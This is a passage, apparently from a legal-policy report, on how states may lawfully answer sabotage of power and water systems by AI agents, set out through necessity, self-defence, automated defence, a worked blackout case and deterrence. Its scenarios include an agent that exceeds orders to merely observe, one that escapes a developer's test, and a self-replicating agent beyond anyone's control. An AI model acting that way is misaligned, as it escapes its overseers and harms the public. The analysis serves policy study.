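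The plea can cover disabling the server in the third country, but only in fairly narrow circumstances. If the utility can pull out its network cable and run the pumps by hand, disabling the server is not the only way to protect the plant. Disabling it also doesn't help if the agent already works inside the plant without outside commands or can carry on from another server. The plea is strongest when the agent depends on one server and is attacking so many small utilities that the government cannot disconnect them all in time.

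The injured state must also consider what else the server is used for. Switching off one rented machine rarely harms a country's essential interests, but disabling a whole data centre might. A fire at a data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 knocked out more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

A third country might object that the utility contributed to the problem by leaving controllers open to the internet with a default password. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the contribution must be substantial, not incidental or peripheral. One town's carelessness probably does not meet that test. The objection is stronger against a government that ignored repeated warnings about hundreds of towns, and a government whose own automated system started the exchange may have no answer to it.

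Lawyers have not settled whether the plea can justify force. The Commission took no position, the Tallinn experts split, and France says that measures under the plea must be peaceful. The dispute matters little if technicians can disable the server remotely without physical damage. Britain does not regard sovereignty as a separate rule, and on that view they may not need an excuse, provided they do not interfere coercively in the other country's affairs. Japan has authorised "remote access and neutralization measures" in its own law, and Lawfare says these rely on a reading of sovereignty that gives states more room to act than the strictest one does.

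### Self-defence while the agent is running

A state may use force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack, and the force must remain necessary and proportionate for as long as it lasts. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, considers force necessary when the victim has no reasonable alternative. The victim need not have tried every alternative, but it must reasonably expect them to fail. Roscini cites the view that peaceful means are almost always inadequate against an attack in progress. That view makes sense for an invasion but is less convincing for an attack by an AI agent, because disconnecting the targeted plant may end the attack. Roscini also lists cyber defences short of force among the alternatives.

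Most writers measure proportionality by what it takes to end the attack, not by the damage the victim has suffered. The scale of the response is still evidence of its purpose. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court held that the United States could not justify an operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft as a response to the mining of one warship that did not sink. If force is necessary against the agent, the obvious targets are the machines that run it, since destroying the neighbour's dams would hurt the neighbour without stopping the attack.

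The location of a target also affects whether striking it is necessary and proportionate. When Uganda claimed to be defending itself against rebels based in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Court observed that taking airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from the border did not seem proportionate to the cross-border raids, or necessary. That reasoning is harder to apply to servers. An agent can run a pump from another continent, so the relevant measure is how closely a machine is connected to the attack rather than how far away it is.

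### Force before an attack

Governments that accept anticipatory self-defence disagree about when an attack is imminent. Under the older standard, the threat must be so close in time that it leaves "no moment for deliberation". Under the "last window" test, which most of the Tallinn experts and Australia accept, an attack is imminent if the attacker is clearly committed to it and the victim is about to lose its last chance of effective defence. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has argued that this test is neither the law nor desirable. Schmitt and Pakkam report that the African Union's members call anticipatory self-defence controversial and seem to lean against it.

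An agent lying idle in a pump controller is a difficult case under either standard. It could act within a second, but it may be there only to spy, and even its operator may not know what it will do. The "last window" test depends on whether the attacker has committed to an attack, and an operator whose agent has strayed has not. The victim can usually remove the agent, though, so it still has an alternative to force. Using force before an attack is arguably lawful only if the victim can neither remove the agent nor isolate the plant, and has good evidence of an order to strike.

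### After the agent stops

Roscini distinguishes an attack that is over from one that belongs to a continuing campaign. He reports general agreement that the victim may use force to prevent further attacks if they are reasonably foreseeable. If they are not, force soon becomes a reprisal, which the law forbids. In *Nicaragua*, the Court found the American measures unnecessary partly because they began months after El Salvador had repelled the main rebel offensive.

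An agent that goes quiet may have reached its goal, but it may also have lost its connection or be waiting. The advisers should look for copies in other plants, access the agent has left behind and signs that its operator has given it another task. International law allows a victim some time to establish who attacked it, but the victim loses the right to use force in self-defence if the danger passes in the meantime. A government that takes three months to identify the neighbour, and finds no remaining threat, should claim compensation rather than use force.

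If the neighbour is trying to stop its own agent, cooperation is probably better than force. Bombing the unit's headquarters could kill the only people who know how to shut the agent down. The injured state can ask for live access to the logs, offer its own engineers and set a short deadline. It should check that the effort is real, since a hostile government could pretend to be fighting its agent to buy time. If the effort fails and the agent is still endangering lives, force against the machines running the agent may become necessary. With the neighbour's consent, the injured state could destroy them without relying on self-defence.

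### Attacks by private groups

The Charter does not specify who must commit the armed attack. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a right against "armed attack by one State against another State". The Court noted that Israel had not attributed the attacks against it to a foreign state and that the threat came from territory Israel itself controlled. The second point allows a narrower reading of the opinion. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that nothing in Article 51 limits self-defence to attacks by states.

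A year later, in *Armed Activities*, the Court rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence because the rebel raids were not attributable to the Congo. It expressly declined to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. The two decisions suggest that the attack must be attributable to a state, but they do not settle the question.

State practice leans the other way. The day after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in a resolution condemning them, and NATO agreed to treat them as an attack on all its members if they came from abroad. Few governments opposed the American campaign in Afghanistan that followed. From 2014 the United States and several allies relied on self-defence to strike Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. But when Colombia bombed a rebel camp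 in Ecuador in 2008, the Organization of American States called it a violation of Ecuador's sovereignty. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (2025) notes that Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 revived the debate over self-defence against non-state actors.

If a private agent's attack killed many people, governments would probably divide as they do over other private cyberattacks, with the African Union's members joining Brazil in asking which state was responsible.

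### States that are unwilling or unable to act

Even if a private group can commit an armed attack, its servers are in some state's territory. The United States holds that the victim may use force there without that state's consent if the state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attack. In a 2014 submission to the UN experts, it applied this view to cyber operations, with two conditions. The victim must first make a reasonable, good-faith effort to obtain consent, and it must try to direct its force only at the attackers unless the state is also responsible.

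France and Brazil reject the doctrine. France holds that a state that fails to stop private attackers may face diplomatic measures, countermeasures or a referral to the Security Council, but not force. Schmitt and Pakkam accept this as a reasonable view of the law, but point out that it leaves victims of the gravest cyber operations with few effective remedies. The Tallinn experts were divided, with most siding with the United States.

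AI agents make the word "unable" dangerously broad. An agent can burst water mains in minutes, while a well-run government might need a day to find the server, obtain a court order and switch it off. If a country counts as unable whenever it acts more slowly than software, almost every country is unable. The test should be whether the host country can act within the time in which the victim could use force effectively, which will often be long enough for the victim to call the host first.

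On the French view, a host state that is not responsible for the attack need not tolerate any force, though it must still act against the servers if it accepts a duty of due diligence. On the American view, it must tolerate force confined to the attackers' machines. A responding state can more easily promise to confine force in this way with a remote command than with a missile, because a data centre has many customers. Iran's attacks on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026 were part of a wider bombardment of the two countries. Just Security judged that this bombardment started an armed conflict between Iran and each of them. According to Opinio Juris, some banking operators in the Emirates reported outages. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) adds that once the law of armed conflict applies, an attacker must weigh the harm to civilians even when part of a data centre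 serves the military.

### An agent that nobody controls

Little legal writing addresses the use of force against an AI agent that has escaped all control. Most of it concerns the duty to protect people. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the human right to life obliges states to address the threat from AI even after humans have lost control of it, and that a state can be responsible when a threat from its territory endangers life abroad. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that the "non-state actors" from whom governments must protect civilians might include AI. Neither argument establishes that an AI can commit an armed attack.

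On the prevailing view, an AI agent is a tool, and sabotage by a tool without a user looks more like a forest fire that crosses a border than an armed attack. A fire can destroy a city without giving that city's government a right to bomb the country where it started. There is a case for treating the agent as an attacker, because Article 51 does not specify who must carry out an armed attack, states judge cyber operations by their consequences, and victims need protection just as badly whoever the attacker is. But all the force used in response would then fall on a state that had attacked nobody.

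It is better to look for a person behind the agent before treating the agent itself as an attacker. If a group launched it and later lost control, that group may be the attacker, at least for governments that accept that private groups can commit armed attacks and that do not require intent. If no one is behind the agent, the plea of necessity allows the injured state to disable servers without force, which is usually enough. That leaves a gap when only physical destruction would work and the host state refuses to cooperate. The Security Council could fill this gap, because it may act on any threat to the peace, even if no one is to blame. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat.

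A more forceful response is not always more effective either. Vermeer, at RAND, found that shutting down the internet to contain a rogue AI would badly disrupt essential services and would probably still not contain it completely.

### Letting software respond

Defenders want automated responses because people are slow. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani's central example in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (2026) is a power grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while its regulators' procedures take minutes or longer. They call this difference the "governance latency gap". When the response is automated, the engineers who set the system's limits in advance make the important decisions.

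Stroppa concludes that a state can safely delegate only retorsion to an autonomous system. A system that takes countermeasures must judge whether an act was wrongful and which state is responsible, and one that invokes necessity must decide what counts as an essential national interest. France treats the latter as a political decision, made case by case. Stroppa suggests that a system could respond to an intrusion by gaining access to the attacker's network without using it, leaving officials to choose the next step. That seems riskier than she allows, because the other side's defenders cannot easily tell unused access from preparation for an attack.

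Part of the objection to automation is out of date, because current language models can read a legal manual, apply it to a described incident and argue both sides. Stroppa says that tests such as scale and effects cannot be put into a computer program, and Roscini relies on a 2019 Red Cross study for the claim that AI cannot grasp the meaning of concepts. Even with current models, though, a wrong description of the incident leads to a wrong answer, however well the model reasons. If the attacker has routed its agent through a hospital's hijacked server, a system that makes no errors of legal reasoning may still shut down the hospital.

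#### One automated system answering another

The worst outcome is two defence systems attacking each other, as in Deeks's competing-systems scenario. One of Margulies's precautions, studying the target network beforehand, could cause this, because the neighbour's system may mistake the study for the start of an attack and strike back.

Each government would be responsible for its own system, and neither could easily claim self-defence if no armed attack had occurred. Keeping automatic responses inside the state's own network makes such a fight less likely. Yazdinejad and colleagues report that grid operators already limit automated defences to network-level steps and require human authorisation for direct changes to safety equipment. But isolating part of a domestic grid can disturb a neighbouring one, so states with connected grids need to agree beforehand which automatic steps to expect.

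#### AI advice on self-defence

Governments can also use AI to advise ministers rather than to act on its own. Roscini thinks a model could help by suggesting peaceful alternatives that officials had missed, estimating civilian harm and forecasting whether an attack will happen again, much as some courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If such tools become common, states may have to consult them, because the legality of a victim state's response depends on the information reasonably available to it.

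The comparison with the courts is weak, as Roscini's own account of the data suggests. Courts handle many thousands of defendants, whereas states have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945. Those attacks also differ enormously, so there is almost no record from which to predict whether an agent that has stopped will attack again. An attacker could also feed the predictive model false evidence that another state is responsible. Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard argue that better prediction should allow states to act against threats that are not yet imminent. Roscini answers that forecasts are uncertain, and that a more distant attack leaves more time for peaceful means.

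Another danger is that ministers will approve whatever the system recommends. A government cannot meet the International Court of Justice's strict standard of necessity by reporting a model's 90% estimate. Roscini would require the system to give its reasons. Officials must also be able to stop an automated operation when a peaceful alternative appears or the Security Council takes effective measures. At the waterworks, a model would probably be most useful for identifying which valves, cables and accounts the government could shut off before considering force.

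### The options for each origin

The table covers cases where the agent is still dangerous and the harm is grave enough to count as an armed attack. If the harm is less grave, the last row does not apply.

| Option | A state's agent followed orders | A state's agent exceeded its orders | A private agent escaped, or somebody misused it | Nobody controls the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for help or shutdown | Lawful, but may warn the culprit | Often the quickest remedy | Send to the operator, the AI company and the host state | Send to host states and hosting companies |
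| Retorsion | Lawful | Lawful, but may discourage cooperation | Lawful; blocking traffic helps most | Lawful; only technical steps help |
| Countermeasures | Available against that state | Available until it stops the agent and repairs the damage | Only against a state that broke a duty of its own | Only against a state that broke a duty of its own |
| Plea of necessity | Possible in an emergency, though countermeasures usually fit better | Possible in an emergency | Available if the strict conditions hold | The best fit, if the strict conditions hold |
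| Self-defence | Available if force is necessary and proportionate | Available on the majority view, if the operator cannot or will not stop the agent | Disputed, especially without the host state's consent | Doubtful; the Security Council may authorise force |

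## A worked example: one blackout with four possible causes

The lawful options depend on who ran the agent, which an adviser seldom knows when ministers first ask. The invented case below considers four possible causes of one blackout. The damage is the same each time, so any difference in the legal result comes from who was behind the agent and what they wanted.

On a January evening, 1.2 million customers of a national grid lose power for 36 hours. Seven people die of cold, four of fumes from generators they ran indoors, two when their breathing machines stop and one in a fire started by a candle. Two large transformers burn out. Engineers restore power by routing it around them, but replacements will take more than a year to arrive. The blackout costs the country €400 million. Traces in the grid's control network show that an AI agent sent the commands that caused the blackout.

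### How realistic the figures are

A customer here is a metered connection, which usually serves more than one person. In January 2026, arsonists cut power to part of Berlin for several days, affecting about 45,000 households, or 100,000 people, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). At that ratio, the invented blackout affects about 2.7 million people.

An 83-year-old woman died during the Berlin blackout, according to Dawn's *Power restored in Berlin after five days* (2026). The same death rate among 1.2 million customers would mean 27 deaths, although a single death is a poor basis for a rate. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal affected nearly 60 million people and lasted up to about 17 hours, UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reported. Euro Weekly News' *Spain’s 2025 blackout one year on* (2026) counts eight deaths, from generator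 fumes, a candle fire and failed breathing equipment. But that blackout happened in spring, and cold kills many more people. Texas attributed 246 deaths to its winter storm and grid failure of February 2021, 161 of them from hypothermia, Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

A US storm in January 2026 is the closest match in size. *Winter Storm Fern* (Shafer, 2026) puts the peak at about 1.1 million customers without power and the death toll at 174, including deaths unrelated to the power supply. Fourteen deaths in 36 hours is therefore plausible, and perhaps a little low.

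The cost is harder to check, because estimates for the same blackout can differ fourfold. For Spain in 2025, CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* estimated a loss of less than €400 million, counting only household spending. The government's upper limit was €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025), and the main business lobby's estimate was €1.6 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). The Danish energy agency, Energistyrelsen, used a survey to value each kilowatt-hour not delivered to Danish users at 176 kroner, or about €24. At that value, the invented blackout would cost about €500 million if each customer would have used half a kilowatt on average. A government claiming €400 million in compensation should expect the other side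 to ask which losses it counted.

### What the advisers know on the first day

On the first day, the advisers have nearly the same evidence whatever the cause. Engineers can tell that commands sent through rented servers in two foreign countries opened the breakers and ruined the transformers, but nobody knows who rented the servers. Hospitals have reported five deaths so far. Legal exercises often skip this stage, when nobody knows who is responsible. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, an invented attack on a power grid, assumes for its legal analysis that a foreign state is responsible, although investigators in the story find the proof only "much later".

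Without the agent's traces, the advisers might not even know that this blackout was sabotage. Spain's prime minister ruled nothing out on the day of the 2025 blackout, and the grid operator provisionally ruled out a cyberattack the next day, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do* (2025). More than 75 people took 49 days to confirm that there had been no cyberattack, and they never received some of the data they requested, according to La Moncloa's *Government of Spain presents the report on the causes of the blackout* (2025). ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published its expert panel's final explanation almost eleven months after the blackout.

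The advice for the first day is therefore the same in all four cases. The government should isolate the substations, copy the logs and send out the traces with its requests for help, but it should not accuse anyone yet.

### A cyber command's agent did as ordered

Suppose a foreign cyber command told its AI agent to black out the region. After a week, investigators may find that the command had previously used the servers involved in the attack, and an ally may share intercepted messages. The suspected government denies involvement. After three months, the injured state may know which unit was responsible and perhaps have a copy of the order.

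Some questions will probably still be open by then. A month after the sabotage of Polish energy sites in December 2025, Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, linked the attackers' servers to a known hacking group in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The FBI connects that group to Russia's FSB security service, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*. The security company ESET instead blamed Sandworm, a group tied to Russian military intelligence, according to Miller's *Russian government hackers blamed for major recent cyberattack on Polish energy grid* (2026). Lawyers do not need to settle a disagreement like this one, because the FSB and Russian military intelligence are organs of the same state, but it matters more to whoever has to predict the next attack. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report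 of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a second heating plant, where the attackers shut down a steam turbine. Working out how they had done it took more than three months.

The command's state is responsible under Article 4, and the damage probably meets the scale and effects test. The accused government might object that the four people who ran generators indoors caused their own deaths, but this is a weak argument because people without heat in January predictably do this, and ten deaths and two ruined transformers would remain. A better objection is that fourteen deaths are too few for one of the gravest uses of force. Lawyers would disagree about that, and the injured state would be the first to call a standalone cyber operation an armed attack. The command clearly intended the operation, and it makes no difference that it wanted a blackout rather than deaths.

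The main difficulty is that nobody can name the command during the 36-hour blackout, while the attack is in progress. The advisers can name it three months later, but by then the power has long been back on. Force would then be necessary only if more attacks were reasonably foreseeable, for instance because investigators had found the command's agents in other substations and could not remove them all. Otherwise the injured state may take countermeasures until it receives compensation, use retorsion, and bring the matter to the Security Council.

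### The same agent was told only to observe

Now suppose the command had told the agent only to map the grid, but the agent caused the blackout anyway. After a week, the evidence may look the same as if the command had ordered the blackout, because the servers and the unit are the same. The other government may admit what happened, but it would also have to admit putting an agent inside a foreign grid, so it may prefer to deny everything. After three months, the injured state may have the agent's instructions, the unit's test records and the time the unit first tried to stop the agent, but probably only if the other government hands them over.

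The length of the blackout is useful evidence, because a unit that noticed the damage on the first evening and did nothing until the second morning cannot easily claim it was an accident. A clumsy probe might trip a breaker, but ruining two transformers suggests a series of deliberate commands. However, an agent can take deliberate steps that its operator did not order, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

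The state is responsible for the blackout on the tool view but has a defence on the actor view. Most of the Tallinn experts would still call the blackout an armed attack, though a minority would not. The blackout is not an intervention because it had no coercive purpose, but force majeure is unlikely to excuse the state.

The best response is to notify the other government at once. If it cannot or will not stop the agent, the injured state may need to use force against the machines running it while the danger lasts. By the time anyone can prove what the order was, the blackout will have been over for months. The injured state may seek the same compensation and take much the same countermeasures whatever the order was, so the order then matters mainly as evidence of whether the command will attack again.

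### A private developer's agent escaped from a test

In this version, a company in a third country was testing an agent that got out and reached the grid. Investigators may get an early lead, since the company had no reason to disguise its agent. Researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). If the agent left similar posts, the advisers could telephone the developer on the first day. But anyone can make an agent claim to be another company's, so the posts prove little until the developer's records match the traces from the grid.

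A cooperative developer should be able to make that comparison within a week. After three months, outside investigators may have read the agent's transcripts, and the advisers should know whether a public body commissioned the test.

If no public body did, no state is responsible for the blackout itself. The developer's home state may still have breached its duty of due diligence, and the length of the blackout supports that claim because it gave the state time to act. Suppose the injured state sent a precise notice in the third hour, and the home state had the power to halt the test but waited until the following evening. It would have had a whole day to act. A government that does not accept due diligence as a legal duty in cyberspace would still deny the breach.

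Lawyers would also disagree about whether the blackout meets the armed-attack threshold. The damage is as grave as before, but governments are divided over whether private groups can commit armed attacks, and a company that never meant to attack anyone is hard to call an attacker. The dispute matters little in practice as long as the developer is also trying to stop its agent. The injured state should ask for a shutdown, request the transcripts and support its utilities and the victims' families in claims against the company.

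### No controller can be found

The last possibility is a self-sustaining agent, which copies itself and finds its own computing power. After a week, investigators have traced the commands to hacked computers in several countries, including one at a university and one owned by a dentist. Neither owner knew about the hack. After three months, the investigators have several copies of the agent and records of what it did, but no sign that anyone has given it instructions since it began to spread.

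This is weak evidence that it has no controller, because an agent with a careful controller would look much the same. Even ordinary sabotage can stay unsolved for a while. DW (2026) reported that German authorities were offering €1 million for information three weeks after the Berlin arson, although investigators had a burnt site to examine and a letter claiming responsibility.

On these facts no state is responsible for the blackout. Some lawyers would say that fourteen deaths make it an armed attack whoever is behind it, but most would need to know who the attacker was, and the agent has no operator whose intentions anyone could examine. If investigators later find the person who launched the agent, the advisers should reopen the case under whichever of the other causes fits.

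Until then, the injured state can ask the host countries to disconnect the stolen computers. If the agent is threatening other substations and a host does not reply, the plea of necessity may cover disabling the machines remotely. But the number of copies weakens the plea, because disabling the university's computer protects nobody if the dentist's can take over. The government would need to disable every copy that matters at about the same time. If only physical force would work, the government should go to the Security Council.

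### The results

| | Acted as ordered | Told only to observe | Escaped from a private test | No controller found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one day | Commands and rented servers | The same | The same, perhaps with the developer's name | The same |
| After one week | Servers linked to earlier operations; a denial | The same; perhaps an admission | A match with the developer's records | Stolen computers with innocent owners |
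| After three months | The unit, perhaps the order | Instructions and shutdown times, if handed over | Transcripts; who commissioned the test | Copies of the agent, but no orders |
| Responsible state | The command's state | The command's state | None for the blackout; perhaps the home state for its own inaction | None; perhaps a host state that ignored a notice |
| Armed attack | Probably | Probably, on the majority view | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
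| Intention | Clear from the order | None to damage; matters on the minority view | None | Nobody to examine |
| Best response | Countermeasures; force only if attacks continue or more are foreseeable | Notice to the operator, then countermeasures until it pays | Shutdown request and claims against the company | Requests to host states, then the plea of necessity |
| Main dispute | Whether fourteen deaths are enough | Whether an armed attack must be intended | Whether private people can commit one, and whether due diligence binds | Whether there can be an attack without an attacker |

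### If the outage lasted three hours

Suppose instead that the lights go out for three hours, nobody dies and nothing breaks. The conclusions about who is responsible stay the same, because attribution does not depend on the damage. The cyber command's state is still responsible for its agent, and a private developer's home state still is not. But none of the four cases is now an armed attack, so the injured state may not use force in self-defence.

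It is doubtful that the blackout was even an unlawful use of force, since it was short and only disabled equipment. If the command ordered the blackout to make the injured state change its policy, it was an intervention and justifies countermeasures. If the agent was only supposed to observe, the injured state must argue that the blackout violated its sovereignty, and a British adviser might find no breach.

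The claim against the private developer's home state weakens the most. Officials have little time in three hours to find the right laboratory, and lawyers could argue about whether the consequences of so short an outage are serious enough for the duty of due diligence to apply. If nobody controls the agent, a state can plead necessity only if another outage is imminent, because the first has already ended.

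### If there were twenty such outages in a month

Twenty outages of three hours add up to 60 hours without power, more than in the original case. If the cyber command ordered them all, the injured state may count them together, because they share an author and a purpose. But even together, they killed no one and broke nothing. Governments that require physical harm, as Thailand does, would still see no armed attack. France might see one if the outages had paralysed much of the country, and Singapore might accept that repeated outages amount to a sustained outage.

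Counting the outages together makes a stronger case that force is necessary, because after the twentieth no one can credibly argue that the danger ended when power was restored. Countermeasures are available throughout, and the injured state should normally try them before using force.

Repetition also makes an accident harder to believe. The command may not have expected the first outage, but by the third it had either failed to stop its agent or chosen not to, and a month of inaction would suggest the latter. If the agent escaped from a private test, the home state has known since the first notice, so the due diligence claim grows stronger with each outage. If nobody controls the agent, the pattern helps show the peril is imminent, but there is still no attacker.

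All of this assumes that one agent, or one operator's agents, caused all twenty outages. The advisers should check each outage separately, since some may be ordinary faults. Even outages caused by the same agent or operator may not share a purpose. On the day of the Polish sabotage, the attackers used the same destructive software against a heating plant and a manufacturing company, but CERT Polska judged the manufacturing company to be an opportunistic target unrelated to the others.

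### Errors an adviser is likely to make

1. Treating a trace to a country as a trace to its government. The draft advice names a state, but its evidence consists of addresses, rented servers and a language, with no unit, order or payment.

2. Blaming whoever was blamed last time. When saboteurs struck two German substations in September 2026, security officials said they could not exclude foreign powers. The government had recently blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack on an airport. Within days the interior minister said that a single climate activist was believed to be responsible, and police arrested a suspect the following week, according to ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). After the Berlin arson, officials had to dismiss reports that the letter claiming responsibility read better when translated back into Russian, as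 Dawn noted. An adviser is making this mistake if the case against the suspect would be almost as strong without the blackout.

3. Treating the model or its maker as the operator. The evidence would fit any other customer of the same company equally well.

4. Counting one source several times. All the reports give the same figures, and each leads back to the same company. Analysts who have worked separately usually differ on something, as ESET and the Polish team did.

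5. Judging the gravity by an early death toll. Texas raised its count from 210 to 246. The warning sign is a figure with no date and no causes of death beside it.

6. Treating an armed attack as permission to strike. The draft names a target before it explains what hitting the target would stop.

7. Accepting or rejecting a claim of accident because of who makes it. Nobody has asked when the operator first tried to stop the agent.

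8. Concluding that an agent has no controller because investigators have not found one. The draft does not list the machines they were unable to examine.

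## Whether threats can deter when the culprit is unclear or the damage was an accident

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), by the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye, describes deterrence as making others believe that they will lose more from an act than they can expect to gain. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after an attack, and deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Nye thinks that memories of the Cold War make deterrence in cyberspace harder to understand. The United States set out to prevent every nuclear attack, but it treats most hostile acts in cyberspace more like crime, which it tries to reduce without expecting to end it.

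### What a threat of punishment needs

A threat of punishment deters only if four conditions hold. The threat has to reach a person or government, and that party has to control whether the attack happens. It also has to expect that the victim will identify it if it attacks and leave it alone if it holds back, because a state that will be blamed anyway loses little by attacking.

A cyber command that orders its agent to black out a region can receive a threat and controls the outcome, so the condition in doubt is whether the victim can identify it. But Nye points out that the attacker knows what it did and can never be sure how good the other side's investigators are. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin 2016) argues that this risk of exposure makes deterrence possible in cyberspace. The condition about restraint can also fail if the victim blames the same state for every outage,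 because holding back would not spare that state from blame.

A threat against attackers will not influence a command that told its agent only to observe, since the command never decided to attack. But the command did decide to launch the agent, and a threat could make it test and supervise the agent better, though only if its officers know that the threat covers accidents and believe that they might have one.

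Threats work less well on private developers and criminals. Governments mostly threaten other governments, and a company worries more about lawsuits and regulators than about countermeasures. A threat will reach the developer's home state, but that state controls a test only as far as it regulates the laboratory. Criminals may expect investigators to name them and still not be deterred, as long as they live where the police leave them alone. If nobody controls the agent any longer, there is nobody to threaten and none of the conditions for deterrence holds.

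The law also limits what a government can credibly threaten, because it forbids using countermeasures or force as punishment. To impose consequences for sabotage, a government must therefore rely mainly on sanctions, expulsions and claims for compensation. Bombing someone over a blackout that has ended would be illegal, so the target may not believe a threat to do it.

Threatening cyber retaliation has a problem of its own, which *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls the signalling paradox. A state that reveals a cyber capability to frighten a rival also helps the rival fix the weakness it exploits. The paper notes that the US Defense Department conceded in 2023 that cyber capabilities held in reserve have little deterrent effect on their own. Nye stresses that a state can respond to a cyberattack by other means, which avoids this problem. Welburn, Grana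 and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, study a game in which the defender can hint at its ability to retaliate but cannot reliably identify the attacker, and find that the hints deter attacks in some cases.

Nye also notes that a victim can hurt an unidentified attacker by publishing the attacker's code, so that everyone fixes the flaws it exploits and the tool becomes worthless. This hurts most when the flaws were rare and hard to find. It will hurt less if agents can easily find new ones.

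### Denial, entanglement and norms

Denial does not depend on attribution. Good defences stop most unskilled attackers and make skilled ones spend more time and money. Resilience, the ability to recover quickly, reduces what an attacker gains from getting through. Nye suggests that Japan might have judged the attack on Pearl Harbor differently if it had understood how well the United States would recover. He counts spare transformers among the expensive kinds of resilience. In the invented blackout, replacements take more than a year to arrive, so a stock of spares would have made the sabotage much less rewarding.

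Some attackers from a major power's military or intelligence agencies will still get through most defences, as Nye concedes. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to make this worse, because attackers may do damage faster than victims can repair it, making once-temporary outages effectively permanent. No recorded attack has gone that far, and the Ukrainian blackouts lasted only hours. But if the prediction is right, governments should spend more on recovery than the usual emphasis on keeping intruders out suggests.

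Some also support resilience for reasons unrelated to attackers. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that countries that absorb AI accidents well could overtake those that developed advanced AI first, because accidents reduce the technology's benefits. A government that invests in resilience for this reason also deters attackers to some extent, though against a straying agent the investment protects the plant without deterring anyone.

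Nye adds two mechanisms that purists would not call deterrence. One is entanglement, which means that an attack would also hurt the attacker because the two economies depend on each other. In 2009 officers in China's army wanted the government to retaliate for American arms sales to Taiwan by selling some of its dollars. The central bank objected that China itself would lose heavily, and it won the argument. Similarly, a Chinese attack on the American power grid would also damage the Chinese economy. North Korea trades so little that entanglement hardly restrains it. Nye repeats this contrast between major and weakly connected states in *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published in The Strategist. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, likewise worried less about China than about lesser states with nothing to lose.

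Norms deter attacks because attackers lose standing with others. This depends partly on attribution, because others can't disapprove until the victim names an attacker. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026) proposes that states affirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure and civilian targets apply equally to autonomous agents. That would make it harder for a government to avoid responsibility for a blackout by blaming its software. However, a government that persuades others the blackout was an accident will lose less standing than one that ordered an attack, so the excuse weakens norms as well as the threat of punishment.

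### Why serious attacks are easier to trace

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that larger attacks are easier to attribute. The victim of a serious attack will fund a long investigation and has more reason to punish the culprit. The attacker needs a longer and more complicated operation, which leaves more traces and offers more chances to make a mistake. Lindsay therefore expected many anonymous attacks but few large ones. So threats may deter an attack on a national grid even though they fail to stop petty intrusions.

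Agents weaken the part of this argument about the attacker, because a complicated operation no longer needs many people who might talk or make mistakes. The part about the victim still holds. A country that has lost power for 36 hours will bring in its intelligence services and its allies, and they can look for the order or payment behind the attack as well as the code. According to Georgia Tech's *Associate Professor Jon Lindsay's New Book*, Lindsay argues in *Age of Deception* (2025) that success in secret operations depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context. If he is right, a better agent will not by itself keep a saboteur hidden.

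Identifying the culprit may not be enough for deterrence. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* that cyber operations have many stages and can serve several purposes, so analysts need more time and knowledge to understand them, which discourages states from relying on punishment. An AI agent may also cause damage when its operator had a harmless purpose. Lindsay's argument explains why investigators will probably find the cyber command behind a large blackout, but it gives much less reason to expect them to learn whether the command ordered the blackout.

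### How suspicion links one attacker to another

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a formal model with several potential attackers and one defender, whereas most discussion treats deterrence as a contest between two states. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it strikes if the gain is large enough. The defender then receives a clue, which may suggest that nothing has happened or may point, more or less reliably, to one of the attackers. It decides whether to retaliate and against whom. Retaliating against the guilty party brings the defender some benefit, but retaliating against an innocent one does it more harm than that.

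The defender can make three kinds of error. It may miss an attack, as Iran did when its engineers blamed faulty parts for the damage that Stuxnet caused. It may see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database, but the intruders were testers the party's Michigan branch had hired. Or it may blame the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

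Two rules follow from the model. If the cost of suffering retaliation counts as 1, an attacker strikes when

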